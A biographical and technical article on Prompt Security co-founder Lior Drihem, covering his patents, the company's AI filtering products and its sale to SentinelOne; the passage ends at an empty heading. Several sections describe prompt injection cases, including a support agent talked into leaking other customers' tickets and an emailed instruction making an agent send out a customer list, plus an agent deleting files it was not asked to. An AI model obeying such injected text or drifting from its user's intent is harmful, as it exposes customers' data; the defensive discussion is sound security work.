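# Lior Drihem, co-founder and CTO of Prompt Security: career and technical work

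## Security engineering at Check Point and Orca Security before 2023

Lior Drihem is an Israeli security engineer and co-founder and chief technology officer of Prompt Security, a company whose software inspects what people and programs send to AI models. Before that he worked at Check Point, an Israeli maker of firewalls and other network security products, and at Orca Security, which scans companies' cloud accounts for weaknesses. He and Itamar Golan founded Prompt Security in August 2023, and the American security company SentinelOne agreed to buy it two years later. Most of the public information about him comes from his company, interviews with Golan, and patents.

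### Terms

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers written requests. A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to an LLM. Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes to make an LLM application follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. It is in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks of such software compiled by volunteers of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their organisation's knowledge or approval.

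A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a web application and blocks those that look like attacks. Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data leaving an organisation and blocks or removes it. A browser extension is a small program that runs in a web browser and can read and change what the user sends and receives. Security products in any of these forms can offer runtime protection, meaning that they inspect and block while a system is in use, whereas testing happens before release.

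### Military service and employers

Prompt Security's *About Us* says Drihem has worked in security for over 25 years and lists the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Check Point and Orca, but gives no dates or earlier job titles. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports in *SentinelOne buys two-year-old GenAI cyber startup Prompt for $250M* that he is a graduate of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and was Director of Innovation at Check Point before he moved to Orca. The companies declined to comment for that article, so Calcalist is the only source for his service in Unit 8200.

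Patent filings are the only source of dates for Drihem's time at Check Point and Orca. Check Point filed an application naming him as an inventor in May 2013 and another, for a different invention, in October 2017. Orca filed one in March 2023. These filings place him at Check Point in the mid-2010s and at Orca by early 2023, but they don't show when either job began or ended. If the figure of 25 years is right, his career began around 2000, and the filings don't cover its first decade.

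Accounts also differ slightly on how he met Golan. In Pulse 2.0's interview *Prompt Security*, Golan said that he started at Check Point and later joined Orca, where he met Drihem. Calcalist says Drihem joined Orca "alongside Itamar", which could mean that they moved together or only that they worked there at the same time. Golan's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand. It would mean that both men worked for Check Point without meeting, which is plausible at a large company.

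### Deciding by program

Of the granted patents that name Drihem, the earliest deals with a gap in the way companies let computers onto their networks. If a company admits a laptop as a whole, it admits every program on the laptop, the mail client along with whatever the employee downloaded last night. Drihem and Amnon Perlmutter, his co-inventor on all the Check Point filings discussed here, moved the decision from the computer to the program. Their patent, US 9,210,128, has the title *Filtering of applications for access to an enterprise network*. Software on the user's computer handles each packet, the small unit in which a network carries data, as follows:

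1. It intercepts the packet on its way between the computer and the protected network.
2. It identifies the program to which the packet belongs by its process ID, the number that the operating system gives to each running process.
3. It checks whether that program is trusted, for example against a white list of approved programs or a black list of forbidden ones.
4. If the program is trusted, it encrypts an outgoing packet. If not, it routes the packet to a different network and tags it for further processing.

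For example, when an employee's mail client requests new messages from the company's mail server, the software intercepts the packet before it leaves the laptop, looks up the process ID, finds the mail client on the white list, encrypts the packet and sends it on. When the server's reply arrives, the software traces it to the same program and decrypts it, so the employee sees only the new mail.

Now suppose a file-sharing program on the same laptop tries to reach the same network. The software intercepts the packet and does the lookup as before, but this program is not on the white list. The software therefore leaves the packet unencrypted, diverts it to a network other than the protected one, and tags it for further processing in the protected network. The patent's main claim (one of the numbered sentences that define what a patent protects) does not specify what that processing is or how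 a diverted packet comes to undergo it. The claim also has no rule for packets that arrive for an untrusted program.

The patent allows for both white lists and black lists. A program unknown to the company fails a white-list check but passes a black-list check. With either list, the process ID identifies the program but does not show what the program is sending, so packets from malicious code running inside the trusted mail client would be encrypted and delivered like any others.

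Check Point's application, published in May 2014 and also titled *Filtering of applications for access to an enterprise network*, was broader than the patent it received. The application claimed any code that intercepted packets, identified the program behind each one, checked whether that program was trusted and acted on the result. The main claim of the patent granted in December 2015 also required the process ID, the encryption, the rerouting and the tag. Applicants usually narrow a claim in this way to get past earlier inventions that an examiner has found. The patent therefore protects a particular combination of steps, and it is not evidence that Drihem and Perlmutter were the first to think of filtering by application.

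### Changing traffic on its way through

Drihem's later work at Check Point mostly concerns the gateway, the device that a company's internet traffic passes through. The abstracts in IPqwery's patent index *Check Point Software Technologies Ltd* share the theme of altering traffic without disturbing the people at either end.

US 10,057,390 covers changes to HTTP headers, the lines at the top of a web request that carry details such as the browser type. The usual way to change them is with a web proxy, which ends the user's connection and opens a second one to the website. Drihem and Perlmutter's method lets a firewall modify the request while the original connection stays open. This is difficult because the underlying protocol, TCP, numbers every byte it carries. A device that lengthens a header in transit has to keep the counts at both ends consistent, or the connection breaks.

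US 10,567,468 applies a similar idea to downloads. A firewall or similar device selectively alters a file that a user has requested, without the user noticing. The abstract doesn't say why, but another Check Point patent by Perlmutter and Daniel Finchelstein, on replacing files with "neutralized" versions, suggests that the purpose is to make the files safe.

A virtual private network (VPN) carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel. When many users share one tunnel, the gateway cannot easily tell which user sent each request. US patent 11,323,426, by Drihem, Perlmutter and three colleagues, describes a system that assigns each user an identifier after login, which may be a virtual network address. Each web request then carries the identifier in a cookie. The gateway reads the cookie to identify the user and removes it before forwarding the request to the website. Cookies are HTTP headers,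 so this method also involves editing headers in transit.

*System and method to detect and prevent phishing attacks* (Dahan, Drihem and colleagues, 2017) describes the Check Point invention closest to Drihem's later work, though it never became one of his listed patents. A phishing page, which imitates a trusted site to steal passwords or other sensitive data, may pass through a gateway's filters in encrypted or obfuscated form. The page is readable by the time the browser displays it, so the gateway adds a small detection module to the page, for instance as JavaScript code. The module runs in the user's browser with nothing installed beforehand.

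The module first checks whether the page requests sensitive information. If so, it looks for signs of fraud. The inventors list dozens, including a recently registered domain, an icon copied from a known site, a page made entirely of images, and a form that sends its data to another domain. A scoring function, which may use machine learning, combines the signs into a verdict. The module can then disable parts of the page, stop the data from leaving, or warn the user and the network administrator.

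Dahan and colleagues also describe a way to protect company passwords that is similar to DLP. The system learns which sites belong to the company and which passwords employees use there. When an employee types one of those passwords into an outside site, the system can block the submission, even if the site is legitimate, because a later breach there would expose the company too. The inventors mention that the detection module could run in a browser extension, among other places. Prompt Security later used its own extension to monitor what employees send to AI tools, though nothing in the record links that extension's design to this application.

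Check Point has since marketed a feature, "Zero Phishing", that also works through the gateway and needs no installation on the user's device. The company's description of it does not credit Drihem or mention the application, so the strong resemblance does not prove that his invention reached customers.

### Cloud security at Orca

At Orca, Drihem moved from protecting company networks to protecting the servers, accounts and permissions that companies rent from cloud providers. IPqwery's *Orca Security LTD* lists three patent filings that name him. Avi Shua is a co-inventor on all three and Yoav Alon on two, and both names also appear on older Check Point patents.

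Application 18/593,216 combines two ways of monitoring a cloud server. An agent is a program installed on the server that can monitor memory and network activity in real time, but it has to be installed on every machine. An agentless scanner reads the server's disks from outside, through the cloud provider. It can therefore cover machines that have no agent, but it sees only what is on disk at the time of the scan. In the Orca system, the scanner detects a new workload (a program or service running in the cloud), scans its disks, and has an agent installed on it. The agent then monitors disks, network and memory and sends a notification when something of interest occurs. The scanner rescans the server, and the system issues a command to fix the problem or change a policy.

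Orca filed this application on 1 March 2024, seven months after Prompt Security was founded. A US application names the inventors whether or not they still work for the company that files it, so Drihem could be named after leaving Orca. The application may also rest on an earlier filing, since an applicant can usually claim the date of a first application made up to 12 months before. IPqwery lists no such priority date, but the publication date suggests there may be one. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after the earliest date they claim, and it published this one 12 months after filing. On that schedule, the first filing would fall around September 2023, or somewhat earlier if publication ran late. Drihem probably did the work while at Orca, but the filing dates do not prove it.

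The other two filings describe ways to fix flaws. US 12,526,301 concerns infrastructure as code, the practice of building cloud systems automatically from written files. If an engineer fixes a flaw in the running system but not in the file, the next build may bring it back. Orca's method inventories what is running and what the files specify, matches the two inventories, and traces each flaw to the file that needs changing.

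The international patent application WO 2023/170635, which names Golan, Drihem and Shua, describes a system for reducing excess permissions. The system records what each user or program does and measures the gap between that and what it is allowed to do. It then tries several ways of grouping accounts with similar behaviour and drafts a tighter policy for each group that still permits everything its members have been doing. More groups allow tighter policies but are more work to administer, so the choice between groupings depends on both the number of groups and the average gap that remains. Orca filed the application in March 2023, five months before Prompt Security existed. Apart from the founders' own accounts and press coverage, it is the only document cited here that shows Drihem and Golan working on the same thing at Orca.

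### How many patents

Prompt Security credits Drihem with "more than 25 patents". An index of American inventors, Patent Leaderboard's *Lior DRIHEM*, has four, all of them Check Point's. It lacks the infrastructure-as-code patent, which the patent office granted to Orca in January 2026, and it covers only issued US patents. Adding that patent, the three applications in IPqwery's lists that name him and the original phishing application by Dahan and colleagues gives nine filings:

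| Filing | Subject | Owner | Filed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 9,210,128 | Filtering by program | Check Point | May 2013 | Granted 2015 |
| US 10,057,390 | HTTP headers | Check Point | April 2015 | Granted 2018 |
| US 10,567,468 | Downloaded files | Check Point | December 2015 | Granted 2020 |
| US 14/985,473 | Phishing | Check Point | December 2015 | Published 2017 |
| US 11,323,426 | Users behind a shared VPN | Check Point | October 2017 | Granted 2022 |
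| US 17/227,324 | Phishing, filed again | Check Point | April 2021 | Listed as pending |
| WO 2023/170635 | Excess permissions | Orca | March 2023 | Published 2023 |
| US 18/593,216 | Agent and agentless scanning | Orca | March 2024 | Listed as pending |
| US 12,526,301 | Infrastructure as code | Orca | March 2024 | Granted 2026 |

That makes five granted patents and eight distinct inventions, counting the phishing idea once although it appears twice. Counting each published application separately from the resulting patent gives 14.

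The count draws on the inventor index, the published text of the original phishing application, all 27 Orca entries and the 100 most recent of Check Point's 153, which go back to early 2012. It could miss older applications, patents in other countries, filings by other employers, unpublished applications and entries that misspell Drihem's name. His own company's website calls him "Dinhem" in a photo description. The figure of 25 may have some basis, perhaps if it includes every foreign counterpart and pending application, but it is about five times the number of granted patents that the record supports.

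The same biography credits him with bringing WAFs, DLP systems and browser extensions to millions of users. The phishing application fits the DLP and browser extension work fairly well. None of the nine filings is about a WAF, and the Check Point patent on reducing false alarms in WAFs names Roy Barda as its only inventor. The filings therefore don't support the WAF claim, but they don't refute it either, since engineers build many products they never patent.

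### The GPT feature at Orca

A project at Orca turned Drihem and Golan towards AI security. Golan told Pulse 2.0 that, shortly after OpenAI released its first API (which lets other companies' software use its models), the two worked on a feature that used GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI LLMs. Orca's product already produced security alerts, and the new feature wrote steps for fixing each problem, suited to the customer's situation, so that security teams could resolve alerts faster. No patent in this list came from the project.

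Golan described the project to Pulse 2.0 as "the first feature within a security tool" to run on generative AI. After Prompt Security's sale to SentinelOne, he told VentureBeat it was one of the earliest, which is the safer claim. He gave no launch date and no measurements of the time saved. He was also imprecise about when the API came out. He told Pulse 2.0, after the founding of Prompt Security, that it had come out a year and a half before, but OpenAI opened it in 2020. Golan speaks for both himself and Drihem in the two interviews, so Drihem's own view of the project and his share of the work remain unknown.

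Golan says they concluded from it that any application with GPT-like abilities would be open to a new range of attacks. He does not describe an attack on the Orca feature, but one could work through the alerts. To write repair steps, a model has to read the details of an alert, which may include file names or log entries that an outsider chose. An LLM receives its developer's instructions and this material as one stream of text, so a log entry worded as an instruction might change the advice the customer receives. Drihem's 2013 filter would not have stopped this, because the company trusts the program sending the data and the attack is in the text it sends.

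## Founding Prompt Security and building its product, 2023 to 2025

Golan and Drihem founded Prompt Security in August 2023 to inspect the text itself. They worked privately for five months, then launched the company publicly in Tel Aviv on 24 January 2024 with $5 million in seed funding. The venture capital firm Hetz Ventures led the round. Four Rivers and several chief information security officers of other companies also invested.

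At the launch, Prompt Security (2024) said it was already helping "dozens of high-profile companies". That week, however, Golan said in Techstrong.ai's *Prompt Security Launches With Platform to Secure Generative AI* that about a dozen organisations had deployed the product, mostly as beta partners or in trials, and that he hoped to turn most of them into paying customers within months. In SecurityWeek's *Israeli Startup Gets $5M Seed Capital to Tackle AI Security*, Ryan Naraine also wrote that the company was still working on the product. Golan's figure is probably more accurate, since he had no reason to understate it.

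The company announced a further $18 million in funding on 20 November 2024, which brought the total to $23 million. Jump Capital led the round, and Hetz invested again. Ridge Ventures also joined, along with Okta, which manages employee logins, and F5, which sells WAFs among other products.

Accounts of the company's growth that year conflict. In the funding announcement, Prompt Security (2024) said it had quadrupled its revenue since January and had five times as many customers. *Prompt Security raises $18 million Series A*, published on Calcalist's English-language site, CTech, quotes Golan as saying that revenue had grown fivefold and the number of customers had doubled. Neither source gives the underlying figures, and a company that starts with only a few customers can easily double or quintuple that number. More usefully, CTech reports that the company had 30 employees and names six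 customers, including the cruise line Royal Caribbean and the software company 10x Banking.

### Who did what

Golan was chief executive and did nearly all the public speaking, while Drihem was chief technology officer. At the launch, the company described Drihem's job as "leading the technological vision and implementation" of its platform, but it has not attributed any particular component to him. The company described its detection techniques as patent-pending, but none of the nine published patent filings found in his name belongs to Prompt Security.

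According to the funding announcement, Drihem spent 18 years at Check Point. He was at Orca by March 2023, so he must have joined Check Point in about 2005 or earlier.

Sources disagree on whether there was a third founder. The company staff directory The Org, in its profile *Vitaly Neyman*, lists Neyman as co-founder and chief architect, as does the startup directory Startupim. Prompt Security's own website and CTech name only Golan and Drihem as founders, and Help Net Security's *Prompt Fuzzer* quotes Neyman only as chief architect. According to The Org, he left Check Point in August 2023 for an unnamed startup and held the same two titles there until January 2024, when his entry for Prompt Security begins. Those dates match the months Prompt Security spent out of public view, so Neyman was probably there from the start, whether or not he was formally a founder.

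Neyman's background also affects how much of the technology should be credited to Drihem. Neyman had founded ForceNock, which Check Point bought, and then worked at Check Point on machine learning for web application security. Prompt Security's filter for customers' own AI applications resembles a web application firewall, and the available evidence suggests that Neyman had more experience with that kind of product than Drihem did.

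After its second funding round, the company hired Yoav Lasman as vice president of research and development. CTech's *Yoav Lasman appointed VP R&D at Prompt Security* says he spent over 15 years at Check Point, where he managed development teams, and then led more than 50 people at the data security company BigID. A head of R&D usually runs the engineering teams day to day, which would have left Drihem more time for technical direction, but the company has not described how the two divided the work.

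### The OWASP list

Both founders worked on the first OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Their names appear among the "Core Team & Contributors" in version 1.1 of the list (OWASP, 2023). The company says Golan was on the core team and Drihem was a contributor.

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, wrote the first draft of the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs alone over a weekend in spring 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, he then led 15 core members, over 100 active contributors and a wider community of more than 400. Drihem had a much smaller role as one of the active contributors, and OWASP does not record which parts he worked on. His contribution shows that he was working publicly on LLM security at about the time he co-founded Prompt Security.

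### Where the software sits

Prompt Security's customers want to control what their employees send to outside AI tools and to protect the AI applications they have built for their own customers. For employees, the company offers an extension for all major browsers. For applications, developers can add Prompt Security's inspection to their code with a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, or send text to the company through an API. They can also route all traffic to the model through a reverse proxy, a server that passes on only what it approves. Golan compared this to an "AI firewall".

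Customers can also run the system on their own servers. Golan told VentureBeat that he chose to support this early, even though it made engineering harder and sales slower. Self-hosting matters because software that looks for confidential data has to read that data. The extension is 186 kilobytes, according to its Chrome Web Store listing, which is far too small to hold a language model. The LLM-based detection that the company describes therefore probably runs on a server, and a bank may not want its customers' records to pass through a startup's server.

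### From pasted text to redacted prompt

The extension must first detect that a page is an AI tool. It examines the page's DOM (document object model), the browser's internal map of text boxes, buttons and other elements, and tracks when the user types, pastes, uploads files or clicks. For example, a page is probably a chatbot, whatever its address, if a long passage of new text appears each time the user submits something. The extension doesn't rely on a list of known addresses because new tools appear every week and such a list would miss most of them.

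This method requires broad access. According to its Firefox listing, Prompt Security's extension requires permission to read the user's data on all websites and to block content on any page. An extension could hardly find unknown AI tools with less access, but this also makes it technically able to read an employee's webmail and online bank account.

When the user submits a prompt, language models check it for personal details, health information and intellectual property. Older data loss prevention software relies heavily on patterns, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. A language model can also recognise that a paragraph describes an unreleased product, even if it contains no such number. The software can record the event, warn the user, remove the sensitive parts or block the prompt, depending on the rules that the customer's administrators set for each AI tool and group of users.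 It then checks the AI tool's reply for harmful content and for internal information that should not be there.

In an invented example, Maya, who handles claims at an insurance company, pastes a customer's record into a chatbot and asks for a polite letter explaining a delay. The record contains a name, an identity number, a phone number and a note about a back operation. The extension has already recognised the page as an AI tool, so when Maya presses Enter, it holds the text back for inspection. The detection models mark all four items as sensitive. The insurer's rule for claims staff is to redact such items, so the chatbot receives only a request for a letter about a delayed claim. It writes the letter, the software checks the reply and finds no problems, and Maya adds the customer's name herself.

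Suppose that Maya had instead described the customer from memory as the goalkeeper of the town's football team, who had just had a back operation. Anyone in the town could identify him, but a pattern matcher would let the prompt through because it contains no name or number. A language model might catch the description, but it might also remove harmless details from other prompts, such as the name of a footballer whose public career Maya was asking about.

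There are no public figures for how often the product makes either mistake. The company claimed "the best detection rate" at its launch, and Golan spoke of a minimal rate of false positives, but neither gave a figure. The press coverage repeats these claims or leaves them out, and the customers quoted in the announcements praise the product without giving measurements. Even a low false-positive rate could be a burden for a large customer. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, a customer whose staff sent a million a month would see about 10,000 false alarms.

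### Drihem's case for the browser

Drihem (2025) defends the design in *Why Browser Extensions Are the Only Scalable Way to Enable Safe GenAI*, a post on the company's blog. He compares the extension with network inspection, in which a device or cloud service reads traffic on its way to the internet. He knew network inspection well because he had spent years working on network gateways at Check Point.

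His main argument is that each AI tool packages its messages in its own format, so a network product needs a separate parser, the code that unpacks them, for every tool. Drihem says such products can handle a few dozen tools at best, while thousands exist. A provider can also change its format without notice and break the parser. The extension avoids this problem by reading the page after the browser has unpacked the messages. It can also distinguish the user's text from the AI's, warn the user before data leaves, and remove the sensitive part of a prompt, where a network product would often block the whole tool.

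This argument is persuasive for AI tools that nobody has catalogued yet. But he goes too far in calling the extension "immune" to changes by providers, since they also redesign their pages, which can stop the code from finding the text box. He also expects fewer false positives but gives no numbers.

Drihem also writes that no network tool can coach employees in the moment. The phishing system he helped design at Check Point is a counterexample, because a network gateway supplied the module that warned the user. But that module ran inside the browser, which supports his broader point about where inspection should happen.

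The post promotes a product and does not discuss AI tools that run outside the browser. If Maya had used a chatbot's desktop program, the extension would not have detected it. Prompt Security had other software for coding assistants and for Microsoft's Copilot. When it introduced a product for AI agents, LLM programs that can take actions such as running commands or sending email, the company itself called network or browser measures "no longer sufficient". That is hard to reconcile with Drihem's claim that extensions are the only approach that scales, unless he meant only chatbots and similar tools on the web.

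Two months later he signed a second post, *Prompt Security Top 10* (Drihem, 2025), on the security risks of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. His only other known public statement from these years is a one-line comment on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new software. In it he praised Neyman and three others for a tool that rates the risks of AI products. Golan hosts the company's podcast, *PromptCast*, and none of the episodes listed on its page features Drihem.

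### The support agent

The incident Golan describes as decisive involved a customer's AI application. He told VentureBeat that a large company in a heavily regulated industry had launched an AI agent to answer support questions. The company had a web application firewall, scanned its cloud accounts for weaknesses and regularly hired testers to attack its systems. Within weeks, a user with no technical skills got the agent to reveal other customers' support tickets and internal case summaries by steering the conversation.

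A WAF would be unlikely to stop this, because the user sent ordinary sentences. Golan says Prompt Security responded by speeding up its work on protecting customer-facing applications at runtime, detecting prompt injection, and keeping one customer's data out of another's conversation. It also added the risks of public-facing applications to its sales pitch, which had concentrated on employees' use of AI. The company had offered protection against prompt injection since its launch, so the incident mainly changed its priorities.

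Golan does not name the company or date the incident, and no other source confirms it. The story is plausible, though, because OWASP had described a similar scenario in its 2023 list, in which a user writes prompts that get past an application's filters and obtains other users' personal data.

The same OWASP list advises developers to give an LLM's tools only the permissions of the user it is serving, and to enforce those permissions in the systems that hold the data. This is a more direct remedy than a filter, because the support agent could not then have opened another customer's ticket to reveal it. Filtering the conversation is still useful to a company that cannot rebuild its permissions quickly, or that has good reason to let its agent search old cases for solutions.

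The company in Golan's story had tested before release, so his account is also a warning about such testing. In April 2024, Prompt Security released Prompt Fuzzer, a free, open-source tool for this kind of testing (Prompt Security, 2024). A developer enters the application's system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, and the tool uses an LLM to write attacks suited to the application's subject. It then scores how well the instructions held up, and the developer can revise them and try again. A rising score shows that the application resists the tool's attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the application will withstand a curious customer who tries something else.

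### What filters can and cannot stop

Security engineers have largely solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for other input, such as a name. The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the name separately so that the database never treats the name as a command. Wilson, who still co-chairs OWASP's work on generative AI, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that prompt injection had at first seemed like a comparable problem that developers could mostly avoid with care, but he no longer thinks so.

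LLMs are hard to defend because they read instructions and data as one stream. In Infosecurity Magazine's 2026 *Infosecurity Europe* report, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel says that no mechanism reliably enforces a boundary between the two. Filters that use a second model to inspect the text have the same weakness, because that model must also read what the attacker wrote. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* calls such filters the most common defence but says they have fallen short so far.

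OWASP ranked prompt injection first again in its 2026 list, but Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it would not make the top ten on incident numbers alone. The project sorted 6,639 incidents from public databases, but these counted for only a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' votes made up the rest. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injections, so that few clean cases become public. That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if successful attacks were rare. Golan's story gives some support to OWASP's explanation, since a company that suffers such a leak and stays anonymous adds nothing to a public database.

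Filtering lowers the odds that an attack gets through, and several layers lower them further. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a filter catches 95% of attempts and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 20 times then has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). A second filter that catches 90% of what the first one misses would cut this to about 10%. Real layers help less, because wording that gets past one model often gets past another.

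Filters also raise alarms. If the application locks out a user after three caught attempts, the attacker's chance of getting past the first filter alone falls from 64% to about 14%, at least until the attacker opens a new account.

Prompt Security's employee product has an easier problem to solve. Maya is not trying to fool the filter, so it makes mistakes only by accident. The evidence of harm is also better. OWASP ranks the disclosure of sensitive information second, and Coker reports that practitioners' votes and the recorded incidents largely agree on this risk. But an employee who wants to take data out can still reword it or use a phone.

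The prevailing advice in 2026 for applications under attack is to limit the damage. OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new list quoted Wilson as saying that security teams should assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable controls on what it can access and do. Fogel also wants rapid detection, because an agent can do harm within minutes. He warns that lists of approved commands have sometimes helped attackers by allowing the commands they needed. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that adding more gates is the wrong response, because an agent behaves differently on every run and nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He would rather invest in noticing failures quickly and correcting their causes. Inspecting prompts and replies at runtime is useful in either plan as one of several sources of warnings.

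## The sale to SentinelOne and what followed

Prompt Security was two years old when SentinelOne agreed to buy it. Calcalist first reported the deal on 4 August 2025, and the business newspaper Globes reported it the same day. SentinelOne announced on 5 August that it had signed an agreement to pay in cash and stock, but it did not disclose the price. The sale closed on 5 September.

Calcalist's *SentinelOne announces Prompt Security acquisition, expands into GenAI security* estimated the price at about $250 million. Globes' *SentinelOne to buy Israeli startup Prompt Security for $300m* (2025) cited unnamed sources who put it at $250 million to $300 million.

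### What SentinelOne paid

Both estimates were far above the price SentinelOne (2026) recorded in its annual report, which was $160.2 million for all of Prompt Security's shares, mostly in cash. That includes $8.6 million SentinelOne held back in case it had claims against the sellers.

However, the recorded price doesn't include all of the stock. SentinelOne issued 1,555,099 shares and took over 415,109 options to buy shares at fixed prices averaging $1.13. It recorded the issued shares at $17.2 million, or about $11 each, in a year when it valued its restricted shares at an average of $19.10. Holders forfeit restricted shares if they don't meet a condition, usually staying in the job for a set time. Accountants treat these shares as pay for future work, so they don't count towards the purchase price.

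At $19.10 a share, $17.2 million covers about 900,000 shares, so the other 655,000 were probably restricted. The annual report doesn't give this breakdown, but the total for the year is consistent with it. SentinelOne bought another company, Observo, in the same month, and the same calculation gives about 2.46 million restricted shares for that deal. The sum of the two estimates is within about 0.1% of the 3.11 million restricted shares that SentinelOne granted in the whole year.

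| Part of the payment | Recorded price | Estimated extra, tied to future work |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $133.6 million | None |
| Amount held back | $8.6 million | None |
| Shares | $17.2 million | $12.5 million |
| Options | $0.9 million | $6.6 million |
| Total (rounded) | $160.2 million | $19 million |

On this estimate, the whole deal was worth about $180 million when it closed, still $70 million short of Calcalist's figure. Separate stock awards to Prompt Security's staff, which the report does not itemise, may account for some of the difference. The report mentions one award to an executive, linked to the integration of Prompt Security and Observo, that pays out according to the acquired business's recurring revenue. It does not name the executive, who may have come from neither startup. The newspapers' sources may also have been wrong.

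Prompt Security had raised $23 million from investors. Globes, citing the data company PitchBook, gives its valuation in November 2024 as $60 million. The recorded sale price, less than ten months later, was about seven times the money raised and 2.7 times that valuation. This was a good return, though well below the fivefold increase in value that Globes' upper estimate implied.

In its accounts, SentinelOne valued Prompt Security's technology at $20 million and its customer relationships at $1.6 million. It expected both to last two years, compared with five for Observo's technology. It recorded another $131.3 million as goodwill, the part of a price that remains after a buyer has valued everything it can identify. SentinelOne attributed the goodwill from the two purchases mainly to the staff and to the benefits of combining the businesses. These values were preliminary and goodwill is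 only a remainder, but they suggest that SentinelOne cared more about what Drihem and Golan's team would build next than about the software the team had already written.

### Other purchases

Several large security companies were buying AI security startups at the time. Cisco had bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 for $500 million, according to Calcalist. In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which looks for weaknesses in AI applications by simulating attacks on them. Calcalist reports a price of $700 million, while SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) reports more than $500 million. A month later, Tenable paid between $100 million and $105 million for Apex Security, an Israeli competitor of Prompt Security.

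Prompt Security's price was therefore closer to Apex's than to those of the two larger deals. The comparison is approximate because the other prices come from the press, which overestimated Prompt Security's.

Calcalist also reported that three more startups, Lasso Security, Aim Security and Pillar Security, had received acquisition offers in the preceding weeks. The reported bidders included Check Point, where Drihem had spent most of his career, and F5, which had invested in Prompt Security.

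### Why an endpoint company wanted it

SentinelOne became known for endpoint security, which protects laptops, servers and other devices. Its software runs on each device, monitors other programs, and intervenes when their behaviour looks like an attack. For instance, a program that suddenly encrypts thousands of files is probably ransomware. But when Maya, the claims handler in the earlier example, pastes a customer's record into a chatbot, the browser behaves normally. The danger is in the text she pastes, which Prompt Security's software could read.

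SentinelOne said in a blog post about the purchase, *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity*, that the product would complement its endpoint presence and speed up its work on data loss prevention for AI tools. It described the change as a move "from AI for security to security for AI".

Prompt Security also stood to gain from the sale. It had a browser extension and a small program that found AI tools in code editors and command-line windows on the user's device, but SentinelOne already had software with deep access to its customers' machines. SentinelOne also had a much larger sales operation. Golan cited its sales channel and customer base as reasons for the deal, and for such a small company they may have mattered as much as the technology.

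### Controlling what agents connect to

SentinelOne's acquisition included a gateway for MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. To search a database or send a file, an AI agent calls an MCP server, a program that provides the tool it needs. The gateway sits between the agent and the server. According to SentinelOne, it intercepts every call and response, gives each server a risk score that can change over time, and then allows, blocks, filters or redacts the exchange. At the time of the sale, it covered more than 13,000 known servers.

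Suppose Maya's insurer has an agent that reads incoming emails about claims, looks up the customers and sends them documents. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the full customer list to an outside address, and the agent obeys by calling the server that sends files. The gateway receives the call before the list leaves the company. It can refuse the call because the server has a bad score, or strip out the customers' details.

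If the attacker asks for a single claim file and the agent sends it through a server the insurer has approved, the call could look exactly like a legitimate one, because sending claim files is the agent's job. To block the call, the gateway would need to check who is entitled to the file, and that restriction is better enforced in the system that stores it.

SentinelOne did not explain how it calculates the scores or how the gateway treats a server that is not among the 13,000, which matters because any developer can write a new one. MCP gives all servers a common format, so the gateway avoids the parser problem that Drihem saw in network products, but it still has to determine whether an unfamiliar server is safe.

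It can also monitor only what passes through it, and an agent can delete a folder by running a command on the laptop without calling an MCP server.

### Linking prompts to actions

SentinelOne responded to that problem in October 2026 by launching Singularity Agentic Detection and Response (ADR) at its conference in Las Vegas (Alspach, *SentinelOne CEO’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At OneCon 2026*, 2026). ADR finds the AI agents in an organisation, governs what they can access, and detects and stops harmful behaviour. Early access began on 21 October, the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access* (2026).

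Chris Corde, who became SentinelOne's chief product officer in March 2026, explained the design to Alspach (2026), in *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*. ADR combines Prompt Security's program on the user's device, which captures the prompt, with SentinelOne's own, which captures what happened afterwards, so a security team can trace a request to every action the agent took. The system then looks for what Corde called drift from intent, where an agent starts doing things its user did not ask for.

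For example, an employee might ask an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent might delete a folder of signed contracts. Prompt Security's software would record a harmless request, while endpoint software would record an approved program deleting files, which approved programs routinely do. An investigator would need both records to see that something may have gone wrong.

Even then, the system has to guess what the employee meant. The contracts may have been copies that the employee would have been happy to lose. People give agents short instructions to avoid spelling everything out, so some false alarms seem unavoidable. Corde gave no figures for how often ADR raises them or how much it misses.

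Corde correctly argued that rival products which inspect network traffic cannot see what an agent does to the files on a device. But he overstated the case when he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, effectively has its model embedded in the program on the user's machine. Anthropic runs Claude's models on remote servers, so a network product can still monitor or block the connection to them.

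In 2025 Drihem had also argued against network inspection, but he preferred the browser as the alternative. SentinelOne now argues for covering the whole device, and Corde said that only companies with software permanently installed there can do this properly. Both men were recommending what their companies sold, but Corde's argument is stronger for agents that run commands and change files, because a browser extension would miss most of what they do.

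Corde also said that simply showing customers which AI tools their staff use was becoming a commodity, although customers still asked for it most often. This feature had been a large part of Prompt Security's original appeal, and its loss of novelty is consistent with the two-year useful life that SentinelOne gave the technology in its accounts.

### Sales under SentinelOne

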